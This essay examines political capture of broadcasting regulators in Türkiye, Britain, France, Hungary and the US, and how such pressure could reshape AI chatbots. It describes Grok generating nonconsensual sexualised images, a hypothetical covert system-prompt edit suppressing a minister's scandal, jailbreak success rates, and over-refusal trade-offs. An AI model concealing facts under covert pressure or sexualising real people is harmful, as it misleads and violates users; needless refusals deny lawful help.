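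Outsiders can assess political control of a regulator by looking at who appoints and dismisses its members, who controls its budget, whether ministers can direct or veto its rules, and whether its penalties follow political alignment. Appointments, budgets and ministerial powers show only how easily a government could capture the regulator, since it may leave even a weakly protected one alone. The pattern of penalties is closer to direct evidence of capture, but penalty records do not show when a regulator has ignored breaches by a pro-government channel, because there is no decision to count.

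### Which channels RTÜK punishes

Because parliament fills RTÜK's seats in proportion to party strength, the ruling AK Party and its allies have a majority, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s broadcasting regulator imposes 99 sanctions, fines outlets $5.3 million in 2025*. They can impose penalties without opposition support. Mehmet Daniş, the council's president, holds one of the AK Party's seats. He was an AK Party member of parliament from 2002 to 2015 and later a deputy minister, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Daniş named head of top media regulator RTÜK*.

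Proportional election is a poor way to choose people who must decide whether a news channel has treated the governing party fairly, because most of them owe their seats to that party or its allies. It is reasonable for a body that writes general rules. Its one advantage here is that opposition parties get seats too. Their members, particularly Tuncay Keser and İlhan Taşcı of the main opposition Republican People's Party (CHP), provide much of the public information about penalties by channel.

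The table gives Keser's counts for the four channels that received the most penalties in 2025, all of them critical of the government.

| Channel | Sanctions in 2025 | Sanctions in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sözcü TV | 16 | 3 |
| Tele 1 | 15 | None listed |
| Halk TV | 14 | 4 |
| NOW TV | 8 | 5 |
| Other television channels | 8 (national channels only) | 18 |

These four channels received 53 of the 61 sanctions on national television in 2025, or 87%. Taşcı separately counted 52 sanctions on opposition stations that year and none on pro-government ones, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s broadcasting regulator targets opposition TV stations in 2025, spares pro-government outlets*.

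The totals are less reliable than the shares. Keser counted 99 sanctions of all kinds in 2025, while the news summary of RTÜK's annual report gives 129. A ministry told the CHP politician Ömer Fethi Gürer that RTÜK had imposed 831 fines that year and another 753 by the end of September 2026, according to Haberler's *CHP'li Gürer, RTÜK cezalarının parasal boyutunun yanıtta açıklanmadığını söyledi* (2026). The ministry's figure presumably includes types of breach that the others leave out. If those extra fines fell evenly across channels, the overall pattern would look much less political, but the penalties for news and commentary would look just as political.

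The imbalance dates back to at least 2022, when opposition broadcasters received 54 penalties and pro-government channels received four, according to the press freedom monitor Expression Interrupted (2023). MLSA's *Sansürün 30 Yılı* analysed decisions from January 2023 to June 2024 and found that criticism of the government, including corruption claims, was the most punished subject.

The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026, when the critical channels in the table received 12 of the 30 sanctions on television stations. Keser told a news agency that RTÜK's attention had moved from journalism to series and daytime shows, and Stockholm Center for Freedom reports that only seven penalties concerned news and commentary. Pro-government channels are not immune. In June RTÜK fined one of them, ATV, over the daytime programme *Esra Erol'da*, which had never been fined before, according to Haberler's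 *RTÜK'ten kanallara ceza yağdı! Biri ilk kez listede* (2026). But part of the change is less reassuring, because Tele 1 had been under government trusteeship since October 2025 and received no fines after that.

### Fines, blackouts and a lost licence

In the same batch of decisions as the ATV fine, RTÜK fined Sözcü TV 1% over an interview with Özgür Özel, then leader of the CHP. Özel had alleged that the justice minister, Akın Gürlek, was using an encrypted phone to pass President Erdoğan information about court proceedings. Turkish Minute's *Turkey’s broadcast regulator fines station over main opposition leader’s criticism* (2026) reports that RTÜK applied the clause on impartiality, truthfulness and the free formation of opinion. Taşcı objected that the minister could have issued a denial or used his right of reply.

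RTÜK imposed its longest blackouts in 2025. It suspended Sözcü TV for ten days over its live coverage of protests against an operation targeting Istanbul's opposition-run city government. According to Expression Interrupted, it also suspended Halk TV for ten days after a nuclear engineer said on air that Türkiye was becoming "more sectarian" rather than more religious. Tele 1 received a five-day suspension and a 5% fine over remarks by its editor-in-chief (Stockholm Center for Freedom's *RTÜK hits pro-opposition network with broadcasting ban, fine*). These penalties also affect what channels are willing to air afterwards. Susma24's *Heavy penalties from RTÜK* reports that Sözcü TV would lose its licence if it received a second ten-day suspension.

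Açık Radyo, an independent Istanbul station founded in 1995, lost its licence. On 24 April 2024 a guest referred to the mass killings of Armenians in the late Ottoman Empire as genocide, a description the Turkish state rejects. RTÜK imposed the maximum fine and suspended the programme for five broadcasts. The station paid the fine but kept the programme on air. It says it could not open the electronic attachment that listed the suspension dates, and that RTÜK did not respond when it reported the problem. RTÜK revoked the licence on 3 July, and the station left the air in October and moved online. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the decision, and the station has now taken the case to the Constitutional Court, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Açık Radyo takes license revocation case to Turkey’s top court*.

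The legal ground for the revocation was therefore the missed suspension, not the guest's words. The station's founder, Ömer Madra, also rejected the simpler account in an interview with Utucu (2024), in *Shuttered Turkish radio station denies licence was cancelled*. An RTÜK official told VOA that the law made revocation compulsory once a station ignored a suspension. That may be correct, but it doesn't explain why RTÜK chose the maximum penalty for a few words by a guest, or why it didn't send the dates again.

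### RTÜK's defence

Ebubekir Şahin, Daniş's predecessor, said in 2021 that the council did not distinguish between opposition and other channels. He said opposition channels kept making mistakes in pursuit of ratings and then presented themselves as victims. Taşcı answered with that year's figures, published in Duvar English's *Data refutes Turkish media watchdog head’s claim of ‘not discriminating’ against broadcasters* (2021). Four critical channels had received 50 penalties in total, while six others, including the pro-government A Haber and Kanal 7, had received none.

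Şahin was partly right. A channel that fills its evenings with live political argument will break rules on accuracy and insults more often than one that reads out ministers' statements, so even a neutral regulator would penalise it more. But the gap is too large for this to explain. The four critical channels averaged 12.5 penalties each. If the other six had broken the rules only a fifth as often, an even-handed regulator would have given them about 15 penalties in total. Taşcı chose which channels to list, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but the later counts show the same pattern.

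RTÜK's reasons in individual cases are often more defensible than its overall record. In June 2026 it fined Halk TV and Koza TV for breaking a court's ban on reporting about a care centre in Batman (Haberler's *RTÜK'ten Halk Tv ve Koza Tv'ye Para Cezası*, 2026). In October it fined Sözcü TV and Koza TV over their coverage of an investigation into an investment fund. A guest on Sözcü TV had alleged that the trade minister was an early investor. On Koza TV, someone said that everyone in the government was involved in a swindle, and RTÜK complained that the presenter had not asked for a source (Anadolu Ajansı's *RTÜK, Sözcü TV ve KOZA TV'ye idari para cezası verdi*). Medyascope's *Koza TV ve SZC TV'ye fon krizi yayınları nedeniyle ceza* (2026) reports that both October fines were 3%, the upper limit.

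A British or French regulator might also want a presenter to challenge such a sweeping accusation, but RTÜK's choice of cases and the severity of its penalties look political. Less than two weeks later, RTÜK fined both channels again, Koza TV over the same investigation and Sözcü TV over its coverage of the arrest of Murat Ağırel, a journalist who had been a guest on one of the programmes that led to the earlier fine (Euronews' *RTÜK'ten Sözcü TV ve KOZA TV'ye ceza* (2026)).

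According to Düşünce Suçu?!na Karşı Girişim's *RTÜK's legal record* (2025), Keser said that the Council of State had annulled 51% of RTÜK's sanctions over five years, presumably counting only those that reached the court. Either incompetence or political capture could explain that rate, but honest errors should affect both political sides, and most of RTÜK's penalties for political content have fallen on one. The evidence for capture is therefore strong for news and commentary but much weaker for the fines on daytime shows.

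### Warnings instead of penalties

RTÜK also influences broadcasters without issuing formal decisions. In March 2025, during protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, Şahin publicly threatened long suspensions and licence revocations. Many channels then ended their live broadcasts from the protest sites, according to NUNS's *Turkish Media Regulator Embraces New Role*. Broadcasters could not challenge this warning in court as they could a fine, and counts of sanctions do not include the lost coverage. Şahin issued a similar warning that September, according to Turkish Minute.

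Licensing can work the same way. In 2025 RTÜK gave several online outlets, including the YouTube channel of the journalist Fatih Altaylı, 72 hours to get a licence or be blocked. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle had refused such a demand in 2022, and a court blocked its Turkish site. If Türkiye required licences for AI services, a regulator could enforce that requirement selectively too.

### Ofcom and ministers

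Ofcom's appointments have limited formal protection from political influence. A committee of members of parliament questions the minister's candidate for chair but cannot veto the appointment. In 2021 an interview panel found Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail* and reportedly the prime minister's favourite, unsuitable for the post. The government reran the competition, but Dacre withdrew and the job went to Michael Grade, a broadcasting executive and Conservative member of the House of Lords. Industry fees fund Ofcom, which gives it some protection from politically motivated budget cuts, although the government caps its spending.

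Ministers have more influence over online rules than over the Broadcasting Code, which Ofcom writes itself. Under the Online Safety Act, a minister can set strategic priorities that Ofcom must take into account, and can direct it to change a draft code before it goes to Parliament for certain reasons, including national security and public safety. Together with the new power to extend the Act to AI services by regulation, these powers give a minister a say in which chatbots Ofcom supervises and what precautions their providers should take.

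Under British law, a minister can control television even more directly, by requiring Ofcom to order licence holders not to broadcast specified material. From 1988 to 1994, the government used an older version of this power to keep the voices of Sinn Féin and other Northern Irish groups off the air, and broadcasters had actors read the words instead. The minister could give the order directly, so the government did not need to capture the regulator.

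Ofcom's decisions nevertheless count against capture. It ruled against GB News over the Rishi Sunak programme while he was still prime minister, and a captured regulator would be unlikely to punish a channel for treating the head of the government too favourably. Ofcom's fine on RT suited ministers, but the channel's repeated breaches gave it ample grounds. Critics on the left, such as Good Law Project, accuse Ofcom of leniency towards right-wing channels, while GB News complains of harassment. Complaints from both sides make simple government control less likely, though they don't prove that Ofcom is fair, since it could be unfair to each side at different times.

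### Arcom and its critics

France protects six of Arcom's nine seats from political control better than it protects the post of Arcom president. The heads of the two chambers of parliament choose these six members, and each needs three fifths of the votes cast in a committee. The head of state chooses the president, and parliament can block that choice only if three fifths of the votes in the two chambers' committees are against it, as the committee chair explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 20* (2024). If 60 people voted, an ordinary member would need 36 votes in favour, while the president would need only 25.

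Requiring a three-fifths majority usually forces parties to agree on a candidate. But Arcom can't meet unless every seat is filled, as Emmanuel Grégoire warned colleagues before a vote in January 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 22*, 2025). A little over two fifths of one committee could therefore halt the regulator by rejecting candidates. The six parliamentary appointees serve staggered terms, with a third leaving every two years, so a new majority can't replace them all at once.

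Martin Ajdari, whom President Macron chose to lead Arcom, had run the private offices of two Socialist culture ministers. Careers like this are common among senior French officials. Critics can easily use them to question Arcom's independence, but they don't show that anyone gives Arcom orders. Parliament votes on Arcom's budget, so the regulator's request for more staff leaves it somewhat dependent on the politicians whose airtime it monitors.

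Right-wing supporters of C8 called the loss of its frequency political censorship, while critics on the left think Arcom has been far too gentle with CNews, which belongs to the same group, controlled by the conservative billionaire Vincent Bolloré. Arcom's decisions don't fit either complaint very well. In the round that removed C8, it also turned down NRJ12, an entertainment channel with little political content, and kept CNews. The Conseil d'État has ruled on both C8 and CNews, so critics on both sides have had a court to appeal to.

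### Hungary and the United States

Hungary's Media Council shows that a supermajority requirement can fail to prevent political control. Parliament elects members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote, a requirement that looks stricter than the French rule. But in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won two thirds of the seats, created the council and filled it without needing opposition votes. A high threshold protects a regulator only while no single group can reach it. Long terms prolong the problem because members can outlast the government that picked them.

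In 2020 the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a talk station critical of the government. It cited minor breaches, including late reports on how much Hungarian music the station played. Klubrádió lost its frequency in February 2021 and continued online. As with Açık Radyo, the regulator punished a critical station for paperwork failures, so it never had to object openly to the station's opinions. The European Commission considered the refusal disproportionate and discriminatory and took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice in July 2022, 17 months after the station went off the air.

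In the American case, the broadcasting regulator, the FCC, imposed no penalty. The Senate confirms its five commissioners, no more than three of whom can belong to one party, and the president picks the chair from among them. On 17 September 2025 the chair, Brendan Carr, criticised remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said on a podcast, and he mentioned possible action against stations. Within hours Nexstar, which owned many local ABC stations and needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme. ABC then suspended it.

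Carr denied having threatened anyone and described the suspension as a business decision. The companies had other reasons to worry, including angry viewers and advertisers, so it is impossible to say how much his words contributed, but the timing and the pending merger make it hard to believe they played no part. Because a well-known programme had visibly vanished, there were protests, cancelled subscriptions and criticism from some Republicans, and it was back on ABC within a week. In December Carr told a Senate committee that the FCC was not formally independent of the president.

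### How far independence rules help

EU law sets conditions meant to prevent the capture of media regulators. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, revised in 2018, requires them to be legally distinct from the government and to take no instructions when applying the directive. They must have enough money and staff, and governments may dismiss their heads only for published reasons. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, gives them more tasks under the same guarantees. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act also require national authorities to act independently.

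These rules govern Hungary as well as France, so they don't prevent capture by themselves. They cover how regulators should behave in office much more fully than how to choose members who will behave that way. The European Commission, which supervises ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, is itself a political executive rather than an independent regulator. Its commissioners come from 27 countries and several parties, which makes capture by one government unlikely, but it is still open to outside pressure, for example when another country links digital rules to trade.

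The Media Pluralism Monitor, run by a research centre at the European University Institute in Florence, assesses media regulators in EU countries and several candidate countries, including Türkiye. Local experts answer a standard questionnaire, and the centre converts their answers into risk scores from 0% to 100%, with roughly the top third counting as high risk. One indicator covers the media authority's appointments, budget, powers and actual independence. Because this indicator combines law and practice, it can hide cases where a regulator is independent in law but not in practice. If half the questions concerned law and half practice, with equal weight, a country with perfect laws and a regulator that always obeyed the government would score 50%, or medium risk.

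Reporters Without Borders ranked Türkiye 159th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025 and 163rd in 2026. The ranking reflects arrests, media ownership and violence as well as regulation, so it can't show how much of Türkiye's low position is due to RTÜK, its broadcasting regulator.

### Would capture be worse for AI?

Suppose a minister dislikes how a popular chatbot describes a corruption case. An official from a captured regulator phones the provider and asks for more "balanced" answers. The provider adds a line to its system instructions, telling the model to mention the allegations only if the user asks about them directly. After that, users who ask for a short biography of the minister get one that leaves out the case. Capture would arguably be worse for AI than for television because the pressure is informal, there is no missing programme for the public to notice, and one small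 change affects every user.

Broadcasters already face informal pressure, as the Kimmel affair and RTÜK's warning in March 2025 show, but fewer people are likely to find out when the pressure is on an AI provider. If a broadcaster cancels an interview, the guest, the presenter and the production team all know about it, and any of them can complain. Very few employees may know why a provider changed one line of its chatbot's instructions. If the chatbot stops mentioning a minister's critics as a result, those critics have no contract with the provider and do not know that the chatbot used to mention them.

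Outsiders can detect changes in a chatbot's answers by asking it the same questions regularly. If 60% of its biographies of a minister mentioned a corruption case before a change and 50% did afterwards, a researcher would need about 400 requests in each period to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The requests cost little, but someone must have been asking about that minister before the change. If a change is limited to one country, a simpler method is to compare the answers users get there with those users get abroad.

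Crude changes are easy to spot. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Users noticed almost immediately, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. An omission would be much harder to detect, because a biography that leaves out a corruption case looks normal. Sampling answers also can't show why they changed, since providers update their models often and the cause may be a phone call from the regulator, new training data or a general attempt to avoid defamation.

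Where a single service dominates, the most worrying part of the argument is that one change to a chatbot can reach everyone who uses it. A captured television regulator has to intimidate channels one at a time, and RTÜK has spent years penalising Halk TV without silencing it. But a user who distrusts one chatbot can ask another or read a newspaper, so the effect on public opinion depends on how many providers give in. A change that reaches more users is also more likely to be noticed.

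Courts are better at remedying formal orders than informal pressure such as phone calls. A provider can challenge a fine or a block, and the annulments in Türkiye show that judges sometimes side with the broadcaster even there. The US Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing other people's speech. But somebody has to bring the case, and Disney, which owns ABC, resolved the Kimmel affair without suing the FCC. A provider may prefer to keep the regulator happy, and the users who got the altered biography don't know that they have anything to complain about.

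Publishing regulators' requests would deal with this more directly. Several large internet companies already report how often governments ask them to remove material, and chatbot providers could do the same for requests to change lawful answers, naming the authority, the subject and how they responded. A law could also require regulators to put such requests in writing and publish them within, say, 30 days. A captured regulator might ignore the law and phone the provider anyway, but the provider would have a good reason to refuse, and an employee who leaked the call would be exposing a breach of the law. Voluntary publication is less dependable, because the companies with the most to lose from a regulator's displeasure, such as one waiting for a merger to be approved, are also the most likely to keep quiet.

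## What developers change when a regulator can fine them

A provider that gives in to a regulator, whether after a phone call or a fine, will usually make the easiest change that satisfies the regulator, and the easy changes leave the model itself as it was. X's handling of Grok in January 2026 is the best-documented example, because journalists and researchers tested Grok's new limits within days.

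### From switching off a feature to retraining

The crudest response is to withdraw the feature that caused the complaint. Engineers can usually turn off an image editor by changing a setting, so the main cost is the lost business. Geoblocking does the same for one country by refusing requests from internet addresses registered there. Users can get round this with a VPN, which makes a device appear to be somewhere else. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) cites a survey in which 25% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months. Only 14% gave reasons such as reaching restricted material or hiding their identity, and the other 11% did not say why.

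Age checks let a provider restrict access by age rather than location. The provider may scan a user's face, ask for an identity document or infer age from how the user behaves on the account. It can then exclude children or give them a more restricted service.

Filters score each request or answer and block anything above a threshold. A list of banned words is quick to add, but a classifier that recognises a request to undress someone, however the user phrases it, needs many examples and a lot of testing.

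Such blocking can also stop harmless questions, as it did when Google restricted its chatbot, Gemini. In February 2024 an Indian minister complained that Gemini's answer about whether Narendra Modi was a fascist broke Indian law. The next month Google said it was restricting questions about elections in India. But it had announced limits of this kind in December 2023, ahead of the 2024 elections, so the complaint was at most part of the reason.

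A provider can also vary system instructions by country, for example by adding a line only for users in Türkiye. It can write the line in minutes but will need longer to find any side effects. An instruction to avoid insulting the president might also make the model reluctant to discuss the president's budget.

To retrain a model, the developer collects examples of the behaviour it wants, trains the model further and checks that nothing else has got worse. It could keep a separate version for one country, but it would have to repeat the work with every update. The times in the table are rough estimates for an established provider.

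| Change | Time needed | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a feature | Hours | Wherever the provider chooses |
| Geoblock a feature | Hours to days | One country, apart from VPN users |
| Add age checks | Weeks to months | Can be one country |
| Filter requests and outputs | Hours for a word list, weeks for a good classifier | Can be one country, though a single worldwide filter is easier to run |
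| Add country-specific instructions | Minutes to write, days to test | One country |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Everywhere that version runs |

Retraining a model also affects users abroad, so a provider has little reason to do it for one regulator. Child abuse images are an exception because almost every country bans them, and one round of training helps a provider comply in all of those countries.

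### Grok before and after X's limits

In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) measured what Grok was producing on X before the company imposed any limits. Bouchaud works for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. On 2 January 2026, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok's account and 20,000 images the account had generated for about 8,500 users. All dated from 25 December to 1 January, and Bouchaud did not select them by content. At least a quarter of the posts were requests for images.

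About 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to classify the images, and checked 100 of them by hand and got similar shares. A sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which makes little difference to a result this large.

About 2% of the images, roughly 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualised. Bouchaud reviewed them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Not all such images are illegal, and the study did not assess whether these were.

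For a separate estimate covering more images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The figure for children is half a percent of the total, so it is based on only about 100 images in the sample.

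X introduced its first limit on 9 January, requiring a paid subscription for some image requests. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Grok told people who asked for a picture on X that they needed to subscribe, while the standalone app stayed free. On X, the requirement applied only to requests made in public replies. TechSpot reported that users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in its app. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that accounts with a paid verification badge generated 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

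On 14 January X announced further restrictions, saying the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also said it was geoblocking the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which TechSpot says include the UK. But the next afternoon The Washington Times (2026) found that non-paying users could still alter pictures with the edit button.

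The limits did affect public posts. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall must have come before the 14 January statement could have had much effect, so the charge or some unannounced filter probably caused it. The New York Times (2026) later found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. That looks more like a filter for particular garments than a model trained to take the woman's consent into account.

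Grok still produced sexualised images in private use. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave the chatbot a series of requests, including some that said the person in the picture did not consent. Malwarebytes, a security company, reports that in the Reuters test Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%), and five days later for 29 of 43 (67%). With so few prompts, the drop could easily be chance. The results are compatible with those of AI Forensics, which sampled whatever people asked for in public, because the reporters set out to test abusive requests.

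Competing systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* reports that far less abuse was visible on image tools with basic safeguards, such as ChatGPT's filtering of unsafe requests. No media regulator had fined those companies over such images, so their safeguards show that a company can prevent much of this abuse without being fined first. They probably added the safeguards because they feared for their reputations or had better engineering habits.

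On X itself, Grok passes the fourth test. The cause of the change is harder to establish, because X's statement ties the geoblock to what is illegal and doesn't mention a regulator. Several other authorities were also pressing the company, so Ofcom was at most partly responsible.

### Age limits on companion chatbots

Ofcom has mostly used age rules against sexual AI services. By January 2026 it had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including one against a "nudification" site with inadequate age checks, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. Nudification sites make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. Age checks protect children who might use these sites, but they don't protect the women whose photographs are altered.

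The biggest change to a companion service happened in the United States. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then. It did not have to change the characters that adults talk to. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons. It was also facing lawsuits from bereaved parents, which could cost it more than many regulatory fines.

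OpenAI chose a less drastic approach. In January 2026 it began using account behaviour to estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18, and gave those users a version with tighter limits on subjects such as sexual role play and graphic violence. Adults mistaken for children can prove their age. Such age checks do change what a chatbot produces, at least for some users.

Age-based protections depend on the age estimate being right. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* warns that some systems may have failed to identify large numbers of children. According to MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026), these systems infer age from behaviour, and Ofcom wants providers to replace or supplement them unless providers can prove the systems are highly effective. Tightening an inference system catches more children but also treats more adults as children,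 and filters involve a similar trade-off.

### A filter that is right 99% of the time

Suppose people send a chatbot a million prompts, 100 of which ask for something illegal. A filter catches 95% of the illegal prompts and wrongly stops 1% of the lawful ones. It blocks 95 illegal prompts and 9,999 lawful ones, and lets five illegal ones through. Less than 1% of the blocked prompts are illegal, because illegal prompts are so rare.

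If the provider then tightens the filter so that it catches 99% of illegal prompts but also stops 5% of lawful ones, it blocks four more illegal prompts and 39,996 more lawful ones, or roughly 10,000 lawful prompts for each extra illegal one. That may be acceptable for an image editor, where a lawful user loses a joke picture. It is much harder to accept for questions about suicide or sexual health, where a refusal could leave somebody without help.

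Fines affect how much legal risk a provider accepts before refusing a prompt. If answering a lawful prompt earns the provider 1p and each illegal answer costs it £100 in expected penalties (the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it), it would save money by refusing any prompt with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being illegal. If the expected penalty rose to £1,000, the cut-off would fall to one in 100,000, and even a provider that was neither timid nor politically biased would refuse many more lawful prompts.

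The calculation exaggerates the pressure from a system-level duty, since Ofcom doesn't fine a provider for each bad answer under the Online Safety Act. Once Ofcom accepts a provider's precautions as adequate, blocking more lawful prompts gives the provider little extra legal protection. The wording of the codes may therefore matter more than the maximum fine. If a code specified only what a filter must catch, providers would still have a reason to block too many lawful prompts.

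A regulator could limit both how often a service answers forbidden questions and how often it refuses permitted ones. A Chinese technical standard for generative AI, which guides companies preparing for the government's security assessment, sets a refusal rate of at least 95% on a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5% on a bank of permitted ones. The forbidden questions cover political criticism, so the standard as a whole is unsuitable for a democracy, but capping refusals of permitted questions is sensible. Even so, a service that refused 5% of lawful prompts in ordinary use would refuse 50,000 in every million.

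Good engineering makes the trade-off less severe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested filters meant to stop people from extracting help with dangerous weapons. The filters cut the success rate of automated attempts to defeat the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, which would still mean about 3,800 extra refusals per million prompts. Weapons are an easier case than defamation or fraud, because few ordinary users ask anything close to the forbidden questions.

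A provider can also add a slower second check. Suppose this check re-examined the 10,094 prompts blocked in the first example, released 90% of the lawful ones and kept 98% of the illegal ones blocked. The provider would then block about 1,000 lawful prompts and 93 illegal ones.

Competition also limits over-blocking, since a user can try another chatbot. It helps less when the over-blocking comes from a regulator's rules and not one company's caution, because the rival faces the same fine. Users' complaints help less than competition, because wrongful refusals are hard to notice. Section 22 of the Online Safety Act requires user-to-user services to have particular regard to freedom of expression when they choose safety measures. The government could write the same duty into its planned rules for chatbots, although a duty to have regard to freedom of expression is weaker than a duty to protect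 it.

### Who can afford the changes

Age checks seem affordable for many services. Ofcom's age assurance report describes their direct costs as "not prohibitively high", but those costs exclude the loss of customers who leave when asked to show their face or passport.

The cost of a filter largely grows with use. Anthropic's weapons filters added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, and a percentage like that affects small and large services alike. But much of the work in legal advice, risk assessments and testing is the same for any provider. If these cost £500,000 a year, they would take 10% of revenue at a start-up earning £5 million and 0.025% at a company earning £2 billion.

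A small provider that rents its model also gets the developer's safety training, and it can use OpenAI's moderation filter for free. But if the model keeps producing something illegal despite filters and instructions, the provider can only switch to another model or ask the developer to fix it. A large developer can retrain its model and spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users.

Rules aimed at powerful companies could therefore strengthen them. A start-up might also find it cheapest to geoblock a country where it has few customers. That would give users there less choice and weaken the competition that discourages over-blocking.

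### Do models give different political answers in different countries?

Political answers are a harder case than sexual images because many are lawful and people disagree about which are right. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl and colleagues asked nearly 20 models to describe about 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and had each description rated for how favourably it portrayed the person. The ratings varied with the region a model came from and, for the same model, with the language used.

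They also varied between American developers, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming regulators, since those companies operate under much the same law. Differences in training data and in what each company considers a good answer can evidently produce political differences without state involvement.

Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) about politicians in English, Russian and Ukrainian for *The silence of the LLMs*. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search would have supplied the information. This matched what Russian censors wanted. But Google was not officially offering Bard in Russia, so it had no Russian chatbot business to protect. General caution about a sensitive subject is at least as likely an explanation as a wish to satisfy the censors.

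The evidence on Chinese models is much stronger. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) repeatedly put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The models tested are old, so newer ones may refuse at different rates.

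The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported a similar pattern in September 2025. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The centre works for a government competing with China, which is a reason to prefer the academic study.

Several facts suggest that state control caused much of this. Chinese law requires providers to control political output, and the government checks services before launch. In Pan and Xu's tests, the Chinese models were more restrictive in English too, which censored Chinese training text alone doesn't easily explain. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's own app watched it start to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square killings and then replace the answer with a refusal, as a filter added on top of a model would. Copies that people downloaded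 and ran themselves did not have this filter but still avoided some subjects.

The Chinese results show that a government can change chatbots' political answers a great deal if it controls market access, specifies the forbidden subjects and tests for them in advance. Ofcom, Arcom and RTÜK have no comparable powers over chatbots, so these results are a poor forecast for Britain or France.

Outside China, a correlation between a country and a model's answers could have many causes. Suppose a chatbot describes President Erdoğan more favourably in Turkish than in English. Turkish officials may have pressured the provider, but the model may also have learned from Turkish news that favoured him. RTÜK could have contributed to that coverage by penalising critical channels for years, without contacting an AI company. This route is plausible because Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found that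 models were more favourable to governments when asked in the languages of countries with little press freedom.

Comparing one model's answers in different countries, before and after a rule takes effect, would help to separate these causes. If answers changed only where the rule applied, the regulator would be the most likely cause. If answers in Turkish differed no matter where the user was, training data would be a more likely cause. Researchers could start collecting answers in Britain now, before the chatbot rules take effect, including answers to lawful questions close to the forbidden subjects.

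### Have online safety duties changed what children see?

Britain already threatens social media companies with large fines, and the results so far are modest. Ofcom surveyed children in March and April 2025, before the Online Safety Act's protections for children took effect that July, and again in November and December. When prompted with a list, 70% of children in the first survey and 73% in the second recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks. The shares were 30% and 31% for the most harmful kinds, which include pornography.

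More encouragingly, the share who said that something inappropriate had upset or scared them or made them uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%. TikTok's share of mentions as a source of the most harmful content rose from 35% to 42%, while YouTube's and Facebook's each fell by seven points. These shifts may reflect what the companies did, or children spending their time elsewhere.

A longer comparison had much the same result. Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, is the first in a series that the Act requires at least every three years. It found no significant change in the share of children encountering harmful content during the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). This measure doesn't capture how often each child saw such content, so a child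 who saw 20 harmful posts a month before the duties and five afterwards would count as exposed both times.

A similar account comes from Ireland, which has its own new rules. *New rules have failed to lower amount of harmful online content* (Casey, 2026) covers the annual report of the charity CyberSafeKids, which also describes "explosive growth" in children's use of generative AI.

On 3 November the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked four people who had helped to shape or scrutinise the British law what had gone wrong. In the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, suggested that harms were multiplying, so a lack of progress might not mean the law had failed. He also thought the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work inspired the Act's approach, said enforcement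 was only beginning and that Ofcom's codes concentrated on removing content and checking ages, two things the Act mentioned specifically.

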